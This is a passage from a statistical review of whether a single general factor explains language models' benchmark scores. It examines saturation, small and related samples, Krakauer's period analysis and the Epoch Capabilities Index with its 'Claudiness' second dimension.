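Developers and testers deal with ceilings by moving to harder benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are near the highest observed. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

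Akhtar and colleagues' count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark of 400 questions as if it had 20, the square root of 400. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.93, in their highest category. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.24, in their second-lowest. When they made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for choosing between benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

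Akhtar and colleagues report that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated, but the trend is weak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, reports their saturation rates as 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% for those under two, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Replacing saturated benchmarks creates what Krakauer calls a "moving battery". Suppose five benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and testers replace two of them with new ones that correlate at 0.50 with each other and with the rest. The first component's share of the variance falls from 84% to 68%, even if the models are the same. The share can also rise if the new benchmarks test closely related skills, because their scores correlate more strongly. According to the essay on measuring AI progress, many benchmarks since 2024 have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step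 reasoning.

Analysts could keep some benchmarks throughout to link the old and new batteries, but few are suitable. *The Price of Intelligence* required at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and a reasonable spread among the newer models, and only 10 of its 64 benchmarks qualified. Of the nine it could check for changes over time, six gave different results for older and newer models of similar overall capability. Leaks of test questions into training data could explain these differences. Leaks that affect only some benchmarks lower the correlations, but if newer models have seen the questions from all the older benchmarks, their scores rise together and the factor looks stronger.

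### Few models, and many relatives

Only a few companies build frontier models, so samples from a single period are small. A small sample can make a strong factor look weaker or stronger than it is, and can make a weak factor look strong. Krakauer ran parallel analysis with shuffled scores instead of random numbers. For four unrelated benchmarks, the first component's true share of the variance is 25%, but in one shuffle out of 20 the observed share exceeded 45% with 22 models and 61% with eight. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.96.

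Larger samples often contain related models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in one family, Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the same architecture, which descend from only six that developers trained from scratch. It also finds that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, so keeping one model from each company doesn't always eliminate related models.

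Exact copies of models make results look more certain without changing the correlations. Suppose 20 unrelated models appear five times each, and two benchmarks correlate at 0.80. An analyst who counts 100 models will put the true correlation between 0.72 and 0.86, but the 20 distinct models support only a wider range, 0.55 to 0.92.

Near-copies of a model in the sample can also change the correlations. Including several reasoning settings of one model tends to strengthen the factor. Including versions tuned for coding, medicine or conversation weakens it, because they differ mostly in specific abilities.

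Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, also produces related models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that distilled models keep detectable traces of the original. If several companies distil the same model, their new models may share its strengths and weaknesses. Those models would then differ mainly in overall ability, so the factor would look stronger than it would among independent models.

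### Who reports the scores

Developers choose which scores to publish, and this probably makes the factor look stronger. In the earlier example of frontier models with a general variance of 0.5, if developers withheld any score more than one point below what the model's general ability predicts, about 42% of the models would still have all five scores. These models have more even scores than the rest, so an analyst who kept only them would find a specific variance of 0.63 instead of 1, and a correlation between benchmarks of 0.44 instead of 0.33.

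Developers also report many of the public scores for their own models, including 26% of the scores in *The Price of Intelligence* and 40% of those on the ten linking benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that these scores may be higher than independent testers would find. If a developer's methods favour its model on every benchmark, the advantage looks like general ability and makes the factor look stronger. But if test conditions vary between benchmarks, with a good prompt on one and unsuitable software on another, the variation acts as random error and makes the factor look weaker.

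### A fair test

A fair test of whether the factor weakens among stronger models would give every model the same benchmarks, covering many kinds of task and hard enough that even the strongest models score well below the maximum. Scores from 10% to 90% span only 4.4 units of ability on the logistic curve, so each benchmark would need questions of widely varying difficulty to suit both weak and strong models. A separate set of benchmarks would place the models on a common scale of general ability, to avoid selecting them by the scores under study. New, private questions would reduce the risk that models had seen them in training.

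One evaluator should run all the tests, with the same software, tools and limits on reasoning. Running each test at least twice would show how much of the residual variance is random error. The evaluator should also publish every score, including those developers would prefer to leave out.

The models should come from as many independent training efforts as possible, with one version from each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a single correlation from 0.8 to 0.7, a test would need about 300 independent models in each of two groups. Using a dozen benchmarks, which give 66 correlations, would reduce that number somewhat, but there would still be too few frontier models. The test would have to include models of all capability levels and look for a gradual change.

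Zhu's study comes closest so far, with one evaluator and a fixed battery. But it has complete results for only 96 configurations, which is too few, and it included only models that companies had submitted. Nine of the benchmarks covered 409 configurations, with 302 in a weaker group and 107 in a stronger one. Those groups would be large enough to detect a big change, but too many of the configurations are versions of the same models.

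The analysis should use a moderated factor model that lets both the loadings and the residual variances change with ability. It should use individual answers or logits, because loadings on raw percentages would fall as scores neared the ceiling, even if the relationship between abilities stayed the same. Adjusting for release date would separate a change with ability from a change over time. If the frontier models are merely more alike, the loadings and residual variances will stay level as ability rises. If abilities separate, the loadings will fall or the residual variances will rise by more than random error can explain. Before looking at the real scores, the analyst should run the same model on simulated scores with no differentiation to measure its false positive rate.

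## Has the general factor weakened in newer and stronger models?

No study has shown or ruled out that the general factor is weaker among newer or stronger language models. The main evidence for a decline comes from Krakauer, who found that the first-component share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, though the later figure is based on only four models. Studies that compare small models with larger ones mostly find that the factor gets stronger with size, but nearly all of those models are far below the frontier.

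### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own reports. The models run from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to systems from late 2025 such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Most model-benchmark pairs have no score, so he tracked the factor over time on only four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Twenty-two models have scores on all four. He divided them into four periods according to how companies were building models at the time.

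| Period | Main development | Models | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Scaling up, early training on human feedback | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models of similar design | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competitors, new designs | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

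Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest in 2023 because every company was improving its models the same way, by training bigger ones on more data, so models differed mainly in scale. Some companies then adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, while others tuned their models for coding, trained them to reason at length or gave them tools such as code interpreters. In his view, reasoning models and tools added a second dimension of ability, and AI is spreading into more dimensions instead of converging on one.

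He repeated the analysis with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first-component share was 92% for seven models from the period up to March 2024 and 77% for seven from the following six months.

Krakauer calls his results provisional because the samples are so small. A revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) is less careful. It cites the fall from 92% to 64% and concludes that "scaling has produced increasing specialization, not increasing generality".

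### Four models are too few

Four models are too few to show how strong a general factor is. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because large correlations arise by chance in such a small sample. The average squared correlation would be 0.33, compared with about 0.38 in Krakauer's last period, calculated from his eigenvalues. A correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks, measured on four models, would be compatible with any true value from −0.91 to 0.98. The 64% is therefore not evidence that the factor weakened or that it stayed strong.

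Krakauer also points to the second eigenvalue in the last period, which he reports as 1.88, well above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. A scaling error makes this figure too high. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for four tests should add up to 4, but he reports the first as 1.8 times the second, or about 3.4, so these two alone add up to about 5.3.

The error appears to come from standardising the scores with a standard deviation that divides by the number of models, n, and then calculating the correlations by dividing by n − 1. This makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of n/(n − 1). His appendix supports this explanation, since it gives the second eigenvalue for April to September 2024 as 0.42, while the main text gives 0.49, which is 0.42 × 7/6.

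With the correction, the second eigenvalue falls from 1.24 to 0.83 in the first period, below the threshold of 1, and from 1.88 to 1.41 in the last. The first-component shares don't change, because the error multiplies every eigenvalue in a period by the same factor. The corrected 1.41 is still above 1, but this means very little, because four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and those three must average at least 1.33. Parallel analysis would be a better guide, but Krakauer says it can't be applied to a sample this small.

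### The fall from 92% to 77%

The two middle periods have more models, and a general factor is clearly present in both. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.91, or 58% of the variance, only one time in 20. With the unshuffled scores, the first eigenvalue was 4.57 in the earlier period and 3.87 in the later one.

It is much less clear whether the two periods differ. Their shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks, samples of seven models would produce a difference that large nearly half the time even if the true correlation had not changed. Using all ten pairs lowers that chance only somewhat, because all ten correlations in each sample come from the same seven models. If we assume that every pair has the same true correlation, the chance is still roughly one in four.

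A real fall could also come from range restriction. Krakauer argues that the passage of time can't explain the fall, because models within one period are only months apart, but his earlier period lasts 13 months and his later one only six. He estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, or about 37 points over 13 months and 17 over six. The earlier models also differ widely. On his 0-to-100 scale of general ability, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58.

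If the spread of general ability shrank by 44% and nothing else changed, the average correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.72. Shortening the period from 13 months to six would shrink the part of the spread that comes from release date by about 54%, assuming companies released models at an even rate. Models released in the same month also differ in ability, so the total spread may have shrunk by less, but the effect is large enough to matter.

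Ceiling effects could also have lowered the correlations. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the earlier and later periods. On a logistic curve, an extra unit of ability adds 24 points at 59% but only 16 at 80%. Some benchmarks were closer to their ceilings than others, which lowers the correlations further. Krakauer standardised the scores within each period, which removes the information needed to separate these effects from real specialisation.

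His date adjustment gives some idea of how much the spread in release dates matters. Among all 19 models with five scores, release date explains 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between. Removing a straight-line time trend from each benchmark lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from about 0.87 to 0.71. (Krakauer's unadjusted average of 0.82 is for a set of eight benchmarks.) All ten correlations remain positive, and parallel analysis still keeps one factor.

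The adjusted share of 77% for all 19 models matches the share for the seven models from mid-2024. Krakauer infers from this that the whole field is now as fragmented as it was in mid-2024. But the 19 models include the seven from the earlier period, when the share was 92%, so their adjusted figure can't describe the current state of the field. A simpler explanation is that both figures are lower because they reflect less spread in release dates. Adjusting for release date removes that spread and lowers the share by 13 points, and narrowing the period from 13 months to six removes part of it.

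### Adding the models one at a time

Krakauer also ran an expanding-window analysis, adding the models in order of release and recalculating the components each time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. The second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9% as he added the later models.

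A change-point test, which detects a lasting shift in the average of a sequence, found a break in early 2024 (p = 0.004). The test compares the real sequence of shares with shuffled versions. However, each window contains all the models in the previous one plus one more, so neighbouring values are always similar, and even a slow random drift could look like a significant break. Krakauer acknowledges this problem.

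On five benchmarks, he reports that the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This measure, called the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 when one component accounts for everything and K when all the components are equal. The last window should contain all 19 models, whose eigenvalues give 1.24, and Krakauer himself gives 1.23 for the full sample elsewhere in the paper. By this measure, reasoning models did not add a dimension. The figure of 1.9 may be left over from an earlier version of the data with fewer models.

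Krakauer attaches the most importance to a change in how much each benchmark contributes to the general factor. The first component is a weighted sum of the benchmarks, and its weights define a direction. He measured how far this direction turned as each model joined the sample. With four benchmarks, it never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. With five, most models turned it by 1 to 3 degrees, but DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4. He calls this "the Great Rotation" and suggests that general ability came to mean something different once models could hand routine work to tools.

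The rotation is small and depends heavily on one model. An angle of 6.4 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 would mean that the weights had not changed. When Krakauer dropped each of the 19 models in turn, removing DeepSeek V3 moved the direction by 5.6 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9. DeepSeek V3 is an ordinary chat model, released the month before DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

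Once all 19 models are included, the five benchmarks' weights on the general factor lie between 0.44 and 0.46. Equal weights would each be 0.447, so the factor is still almost exactly a plain average of the five benchmarks. Krakauer cites a drop in HumanEval's weight to 0.20 as evidence that the factor has moved away from coding, but that number comes from a different battery, with six benchmarks and only nine models.

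### Is there a second dimension?

To look for narrower abilities, Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated what was left. The correlations were 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He interprets MATH and GPQA Diamond as a reasoning group and GSM8K and HumanEval as an execution group, and concludes that improvements in reasoning partly trade off against performance on routine tasks.

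Removing each model's overall level makes some negative correlations inevitable, so the negative correlation doesn't show such a trade-off. The residuals also contain only 10% of the variance in the scores. In the date-adjusted scores, which still include the general factor, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.47. This is the lowest of the ten correlations, but a model that beat the trend on one of the two benchmarks still usually beat it on the other.

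Krakauer also found that the correlation between the MATH and GPQA Diamond residuals fell from 0.92 in the period up to March 2024 to 0.13 in the following six months. He suggests that the reasoning group was splitting up as companies specialised. But each period has only seven models, so the plausible range is about 0.54 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.69 to 0.80 for the second. These ranges overlap, so the data don't establish that the correlation changed.

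The groups may reflect difficulty instead of different abilities. GSM8K and MATH are both mathematics benchmarks, but they are in opposite groups. GSM8K's school problems and HumanEval's short programs are easier for strong models than competition mathematics or graduate-level science. Ceiling effects alone can produce an easy group and a hard group. Krakauer correlated models' scores, whereas Epoch AI correlates their ranks because saturation makes the relationships between benchmarks non-linear.

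The data provide even less evidence about what happened after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer describes the new dimension as separating "depth of search", measured by MATH and GPQA Diamond, from "breadth of recall", measured by the other three benchmarks. But his analysis of the last period uses only four benchmarks and leaves out GPQA Diamond. The scores also can't show the effect of tools because, as he points out, the benchmarks were designed to test models without them.

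Parallel analysis did not retain a second factor in any of the seven samples on which Krakauer could run it. This is weaker evidence against a second dimension than it seems, because the test could have detected a second factor only in the six-benchmark battery. The second eigenvalue there was 1.49, and shuffled scores gave a value at least that large 65% of the time. But that battery covered nine models, too few for the test to detect anything but a very strong second factor.

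A better test of the second dimension is to look for it in other data from the same period. Desai and colleagues tested a group of newer models that begins at about the same time as Krakauer's last period. Among those models, benchmarks meant to measure the same ability correlated no more strongly than other benchmarks did.

### What large samples can and can't show

Larger samples from 2026, including Zhu's 96 configurations and the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, still have one dominant factor. The average correlation between benchmarks has not clearly declined either. It was 0.84 in Ilić's 2023 analysis, 0.73 in the 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac, and 0.79 in Zhu's 2026 data, although each used different models and benchmarks.

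These results make it unlikely that the general factor has collapsed across the field. They can't show how it has changed among the strongest models, because the samples also include weak ones. Even Zhu's 96 configurations, all recent enough to have been tested on the newest benchmarks, range from Llama 4 Maverick to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

For example, suppose we test 302 weaker models and 107 stronger ones on 12 benchmarks. Scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the stronger group averages 3 points higher on every benchmark. Benchmarks correlate at 0.80 within the weaker group.

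| Correlation within the stronger group | Correlation across all 409 models | First-component share across all 409 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 93% |
| 0.40 | 0.89 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 86% |

In the bottom row, the strongest models have no general factor, but its share in the full sample is still 86% because the gap between the groups produces most of the correlation. An analyst who saw only the 86% would conclude that the general factor was very strong, and one who saw the share drop from 93% to 86% might not think the change was important. Krakauer makes a similar point about his expanding window, where the early models hide any late decline. His criticism of large mixed samples is fair, but his alternative, looking at each period separately, leaves him with too few models.

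The group sizes in the example come from Zhu's data. Three clustering methods, which sort models by how similar their results are, each worked best with two groups. The groups differed in overall capability rather than in the kinds of task they were good at. The 302 weaker configurations averaged 13.7 on the leaderboard's overall index, and the 107 stronger ones averaged 37.1. Zhu did not calculate the strength of the general factor within either group.

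*The Price of Intelligence* places hundreds of models on a single scale of capability, so a second dimension would have to appear in how their scores deviate from that scale. But the models were tested on different benchmarks, which leaves too many gaps in the table of correlations between these deviations for a factor analysis. The paper leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

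### Small models against larger ones

Most studies that directly compare models of different sizes suggest that abilities are more closely related in medium-sized models than in very small ones, but none of these studies is adequate for judging the frontier.

*Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) is the largest such comparison. It analysed 1,769 models on a Korean-language leaderboard of five tasks, including versions of HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Some of the correlations between tasks were low or even negative among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but most were higher among models with 7 to 14 billion. Correlations also changed over time. The correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA was 0.01 in the leaderboard's first five months, but 0.5 over the full eleven months.

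Park and Kim conclude that larger models integrate their abilities better. But the smallest models may have been too weak for the tests. They hardly improved during the study, and many may have been guessing on some tasks, which lowers correlations. Stronger models also joined the leaderboard over time, which widened the range of ability and would have raised the correlations by itself.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models. The largest group contained 24 benchmarks for 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 34 benchmarks for 30 models with 10 to 20 billion. They conclude that performance across benchmarks converges as models get larger. But the paper describes a collection of 37 benchmarks, then says 52 benchmarks were used for the larger models.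 If the analysis of smaller models used the 37, the largest group's share of the benchmarks stayed at 65%.

The detailed results in Zan and colleagues' study are also mixed. Knowledge benchmarks grouped together in the larger models, while language-understanding benchmarks, most of which had formed one group in the smaller models, no longer did. The researchers did not extend the comparison beyond 20 billion parameters because they had too few models above that size for stable results.

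The most dramatic claim comes from *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), which describes a transition from capabilities that compete to capabilities that cooperate as models get larger. Amin compared 63 base models from 16 families, each a series of models that one developer builds in different sizes. Base models have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. In the Pythia family, whose eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the bigger models are better at completing passages (HellaSwag) but worse at avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and the two scores correlate at −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation is above 0.78.

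The competition is specific to TruthfulQA. HellaSwag correlates positively with the benchmarks of science questions, general knowledge and pronoun puzzles at nearly every size. TruthfulQA is unusual because a model must learn a misconception before it can repeat it, so learning more can lower its score. A correlation close to −1 is also less surprising than it sounds in a series of eight models of increasing size, because any score that steadily rises with size will have a strong negative correlation with any score that steadily falls.

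Amin also reports that the effective number of dimensions, again measured by the participation ratio, falls with scale, from 1.38 for 26 models in the competing phase to 1.22 for 27 in the cooperating phase and 1.15 for three frontier models. If Amin calculated these from standardised scores on the five benchmarks, they correspond to first-component shares of roughly 85%, 90% and 93%. This would be the opposite of Krakauer's result.

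However, Amin sorted the models into phases by whether TruthfulQA scores fell or rose as HellaSwag scores increased. The comparison between phases is therefore partly circular, because scores will have more dimensions in a group of models chosen because the two benchmarks move in opposite directions than in a group chosen because the benchmarks move together. The frontier figure doesn't have this problem, but it covers only three models, which is too few to show a trend.

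*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) concludes instead that narrow and broad abilities are not more closely related in larger models. It reports correlations between legal reasoning and rationality of 0.14 for ChatGPT-4, 0.29 for ChatGPT-3.5, 0.01 for Claude and −0.11 for Llama. None is close to statistical significance, and the p-values imply that each correlation comes from only about seven data points. With so few, the true correlation for any of these models could be strongly positive or negative.

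*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best results that models reach with a given amount of training compute. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the highest scores on the first principal component rise clearly with compute, while the highest scores on the second and third barely change. If more compute made models more specialised, some should have scored higher on the second or third component. This suggests that scaling up mostly improves what the benchmarks have in common, at least in models that anyone can download. But the analysis covers only the best results at each level of compute, not correlations, so it doesn't measure how closely abilities are related among the strongest models.

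### Correlations among frontier models

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) comes closest to a test at the frontier. It covers 34 models that ten companies released between June 2024 and March 2026, nearly all of them after Krakauer's last period began. The models' scores on GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.72 (plausible range about 0.50 to 0.85) with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects.

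A correlation of 0.72 equals the average among Krakauer's seven models from mid-2024 and is well above the 0.43 among his four most recent ones. If the general factor had weakened as much as the fall to 64% suggests, a correlation this high between fairly different subjects, coding and graduate-level science, would be surprising. Nine of the models also have scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across those nine, the first component explains 82% of the variance in the three benchmarks (the eigenvalues are 2.46, 0.42 and 0.11).

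Amin's sample covers 21 months, however, and scores on both benchmarks rose over that period. Amin did not adjust for release date, so part of the correlation must come from newer models being better at both. This also applies to the correlations within individual companies, because a company's scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together as it improves its models from one release to the next. Amin reports that these correlations are above 0.87 for companies with at least four models, and takes them as a sign that the abilities are closely linked.

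Amin also checked whether the correlation holds among stronger models by leaving out those that scored below 40% on SWE-bench. It fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, but the cutoff removed just two of the 34 models. The remaining 32 scored from about 42% to 81%, so they still vary widely in strength.

The same paper describes a second transition, in which cooperation weakens again in open models with about 30 to 72 billion parameters. In Meta's OPT family, Amin's measure of cooperation rises to 0.88 at 13 billion parameters and then falls to 0.36 at 30 billion. Four other models with 32 to 72 billion parameters score about 0.2. The measure captures how far a single model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness point in the same direction. It could fall without any change in how benchmark scores correlate across models, so these results do not by themselves show that the general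 factor is weaker in larger models.

The five best coding models in Amin's data score within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench, while their scores on GPQA Diamond span 9.1 points. A rerun could easily change SWE-bench scores by 1.3 points, so the order of these five models on it may be due to chance. Any correlation between the two benchmarks calculated from these models alone would probably be low, even if coding and scientific reasoning depended on exactly the same ability.

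## What does a single capability score miss?

A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. These strengths and weaknesses hardly matter when one model is far more capable than another, but they often decide which of two leading models is better for a particular job. The best-known single score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Researchers have found a smaller second dimension in what such scores leave out, and it partly separates one company's models from another's.

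### How the index works

A plain average of benchmark scores would make a model that had taken only easy benchmarks look strong. The ECI corrects for this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that these estimates come from models that took more than one benchmark. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a good result on it counts for more.

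The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the same logistic curve that describes ceiling effects, with a slope added:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability score, its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope that sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the formula gives it an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97) and 59% on WeirdML (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37).

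| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release date, model size or developer. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores closer to 0% or 100% contain little information about its capability.

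The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a 20-point gap is as large as the difference between those two models. There is no maximum, and values can shift a little when new results come in. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That model and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

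### Equal scores, different abilities

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. Their formula still fits well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But a good fit was fairly easy to achieve, because the same scores were used to estimate each model's capability and the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

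Models with the same ECI can have very different scores on a single benchmark. Three models had almost exactly the same ECI in an earlier version of the index, for which Epoch AI has published the underlying results. The table shows their scores on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for a school mathematics competition.

| Model | ECI | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.57 | 73% |
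| o3-mini (medium effort) | 138.58 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (no extended reasoning) | 138.59 | 40% |

A 33-point gap is far too large to be random error between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 must have made up for its mathematics with better results elsewhere. When it could reason at length, its mathematics score rose from 40% to 69%, but its ECI rose by only two points. A model with a higher ECI can also score lower on a particular benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146 and scored 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 144 and scored 20%.

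Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It therefore also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the main one. A mathematics index of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall ECI of 160.

These separate indices can reverse the order of the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's own index is 170 in mathematics, six points higher than in software engineering. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, six more points raise a model's score from 35% to 65% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI,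 and from 44% to 56% if it is as shallow as WeirdML.

### The Claude dimension

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used the ECI's data to check whether what the index misses has a pattern, which it would not if it were only random error. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so he filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of five similar models.

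The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Most leaderboard studies report a much larger share, 70 to 90%, probably because their batteries are narrower than this one, which includes videos, desktop computer use and a factory-building game as well as the usual exams. Filling in missing scores may also have raised or lowered the share.

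The second component was only just larger than parallel analysis would expect from random data. The benchmarks below account for about 80% of it.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
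| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, compared with models of similar overall capability, it is better at agentic tasks, which require many actions in a row, and worse at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component doesn't simply rank models by strength. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and treats it as slight evidence that developers must work on different abilities separately.

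This component would be weak evidence by itself. The gaps in the table are filled in using scores from other models, so the table looks more informative than it is. But parallel analysis is too strict about a second component when the first is large, so a borderline result could easily be real.

Other data show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. That analysis also used Epoch AI's data, so it is not independent of Burnham's. Lee's comparison, however, covers much newer models and finds the same contrast between Claude's software engineering and OpenAI's mathematics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,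 2026), from a different organisation, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

### Predicting the scores nobody measured

We can also find out how much a single score misses by hiding some of a model's results and trying to predict them. If one score were enough, adding a second would not improve the predictions.

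Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) existed. They filled in the rest by matrix completion, which streaming services use to predict how someone would rate a film they haven't seen.

Suppose we describe each model with two numbers, its general capability and its strength in coding relative to mathematics, and that scores on different benchmarks depend on these numbers in different ways. All scores here are in standard deviations from the average.

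- coding = level + 0.5 × lean
- mathematics = level − 0.5 × lean
- command-line tasks = 0.9 × level + 0.6 × lean

A new model scores 1.5 on coding and 0.5 on mathematics. The only values that fit are a level of 1 and a lean of 1, so its score on command-line tasks should be 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. If we knew only its level, we would predict 0.9.

Nobody knows the benchmarks' weights in advance. One common procedure starts by guessing the weights and finding the numbers for each model that best fit the known scores. It then holds those numbers fixed, finds better weights, and repeats the two steps until the weights and numbers stop changing. The rank of the completed table is how many numbers each model has.

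Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried several ranks, and rank 2 predicted hidden scores best. It also did best on logit scores when they used dimensions learned from older models to predict newer models' results.

This shows that a second dimension helps, but not that models have only two abilities. Each extra dimension adds 217 numbers, one for each of the 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which must be estimated from 2,604 scores. Adding a dimension for a real third ability could make predictions worse if the data were too sparse to measure it accurately. With more scores, three or more dimensions might predict best.

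Zeng and Papailiopoulos also analysed small groups of models with scores on all the same benchmarks. In every group, one component explained 78 to 90% of the variance, and two explained more than 90%. This is weaker evidence for rank 2 because the group with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, and six models can produce no more than five components.

### What the second dimension separates

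In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks have positive weights of similar size on the first component. The second component separates long documents and coding from online search and competition mathematics. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude, and GPT-5.4 is among the five at the other end.

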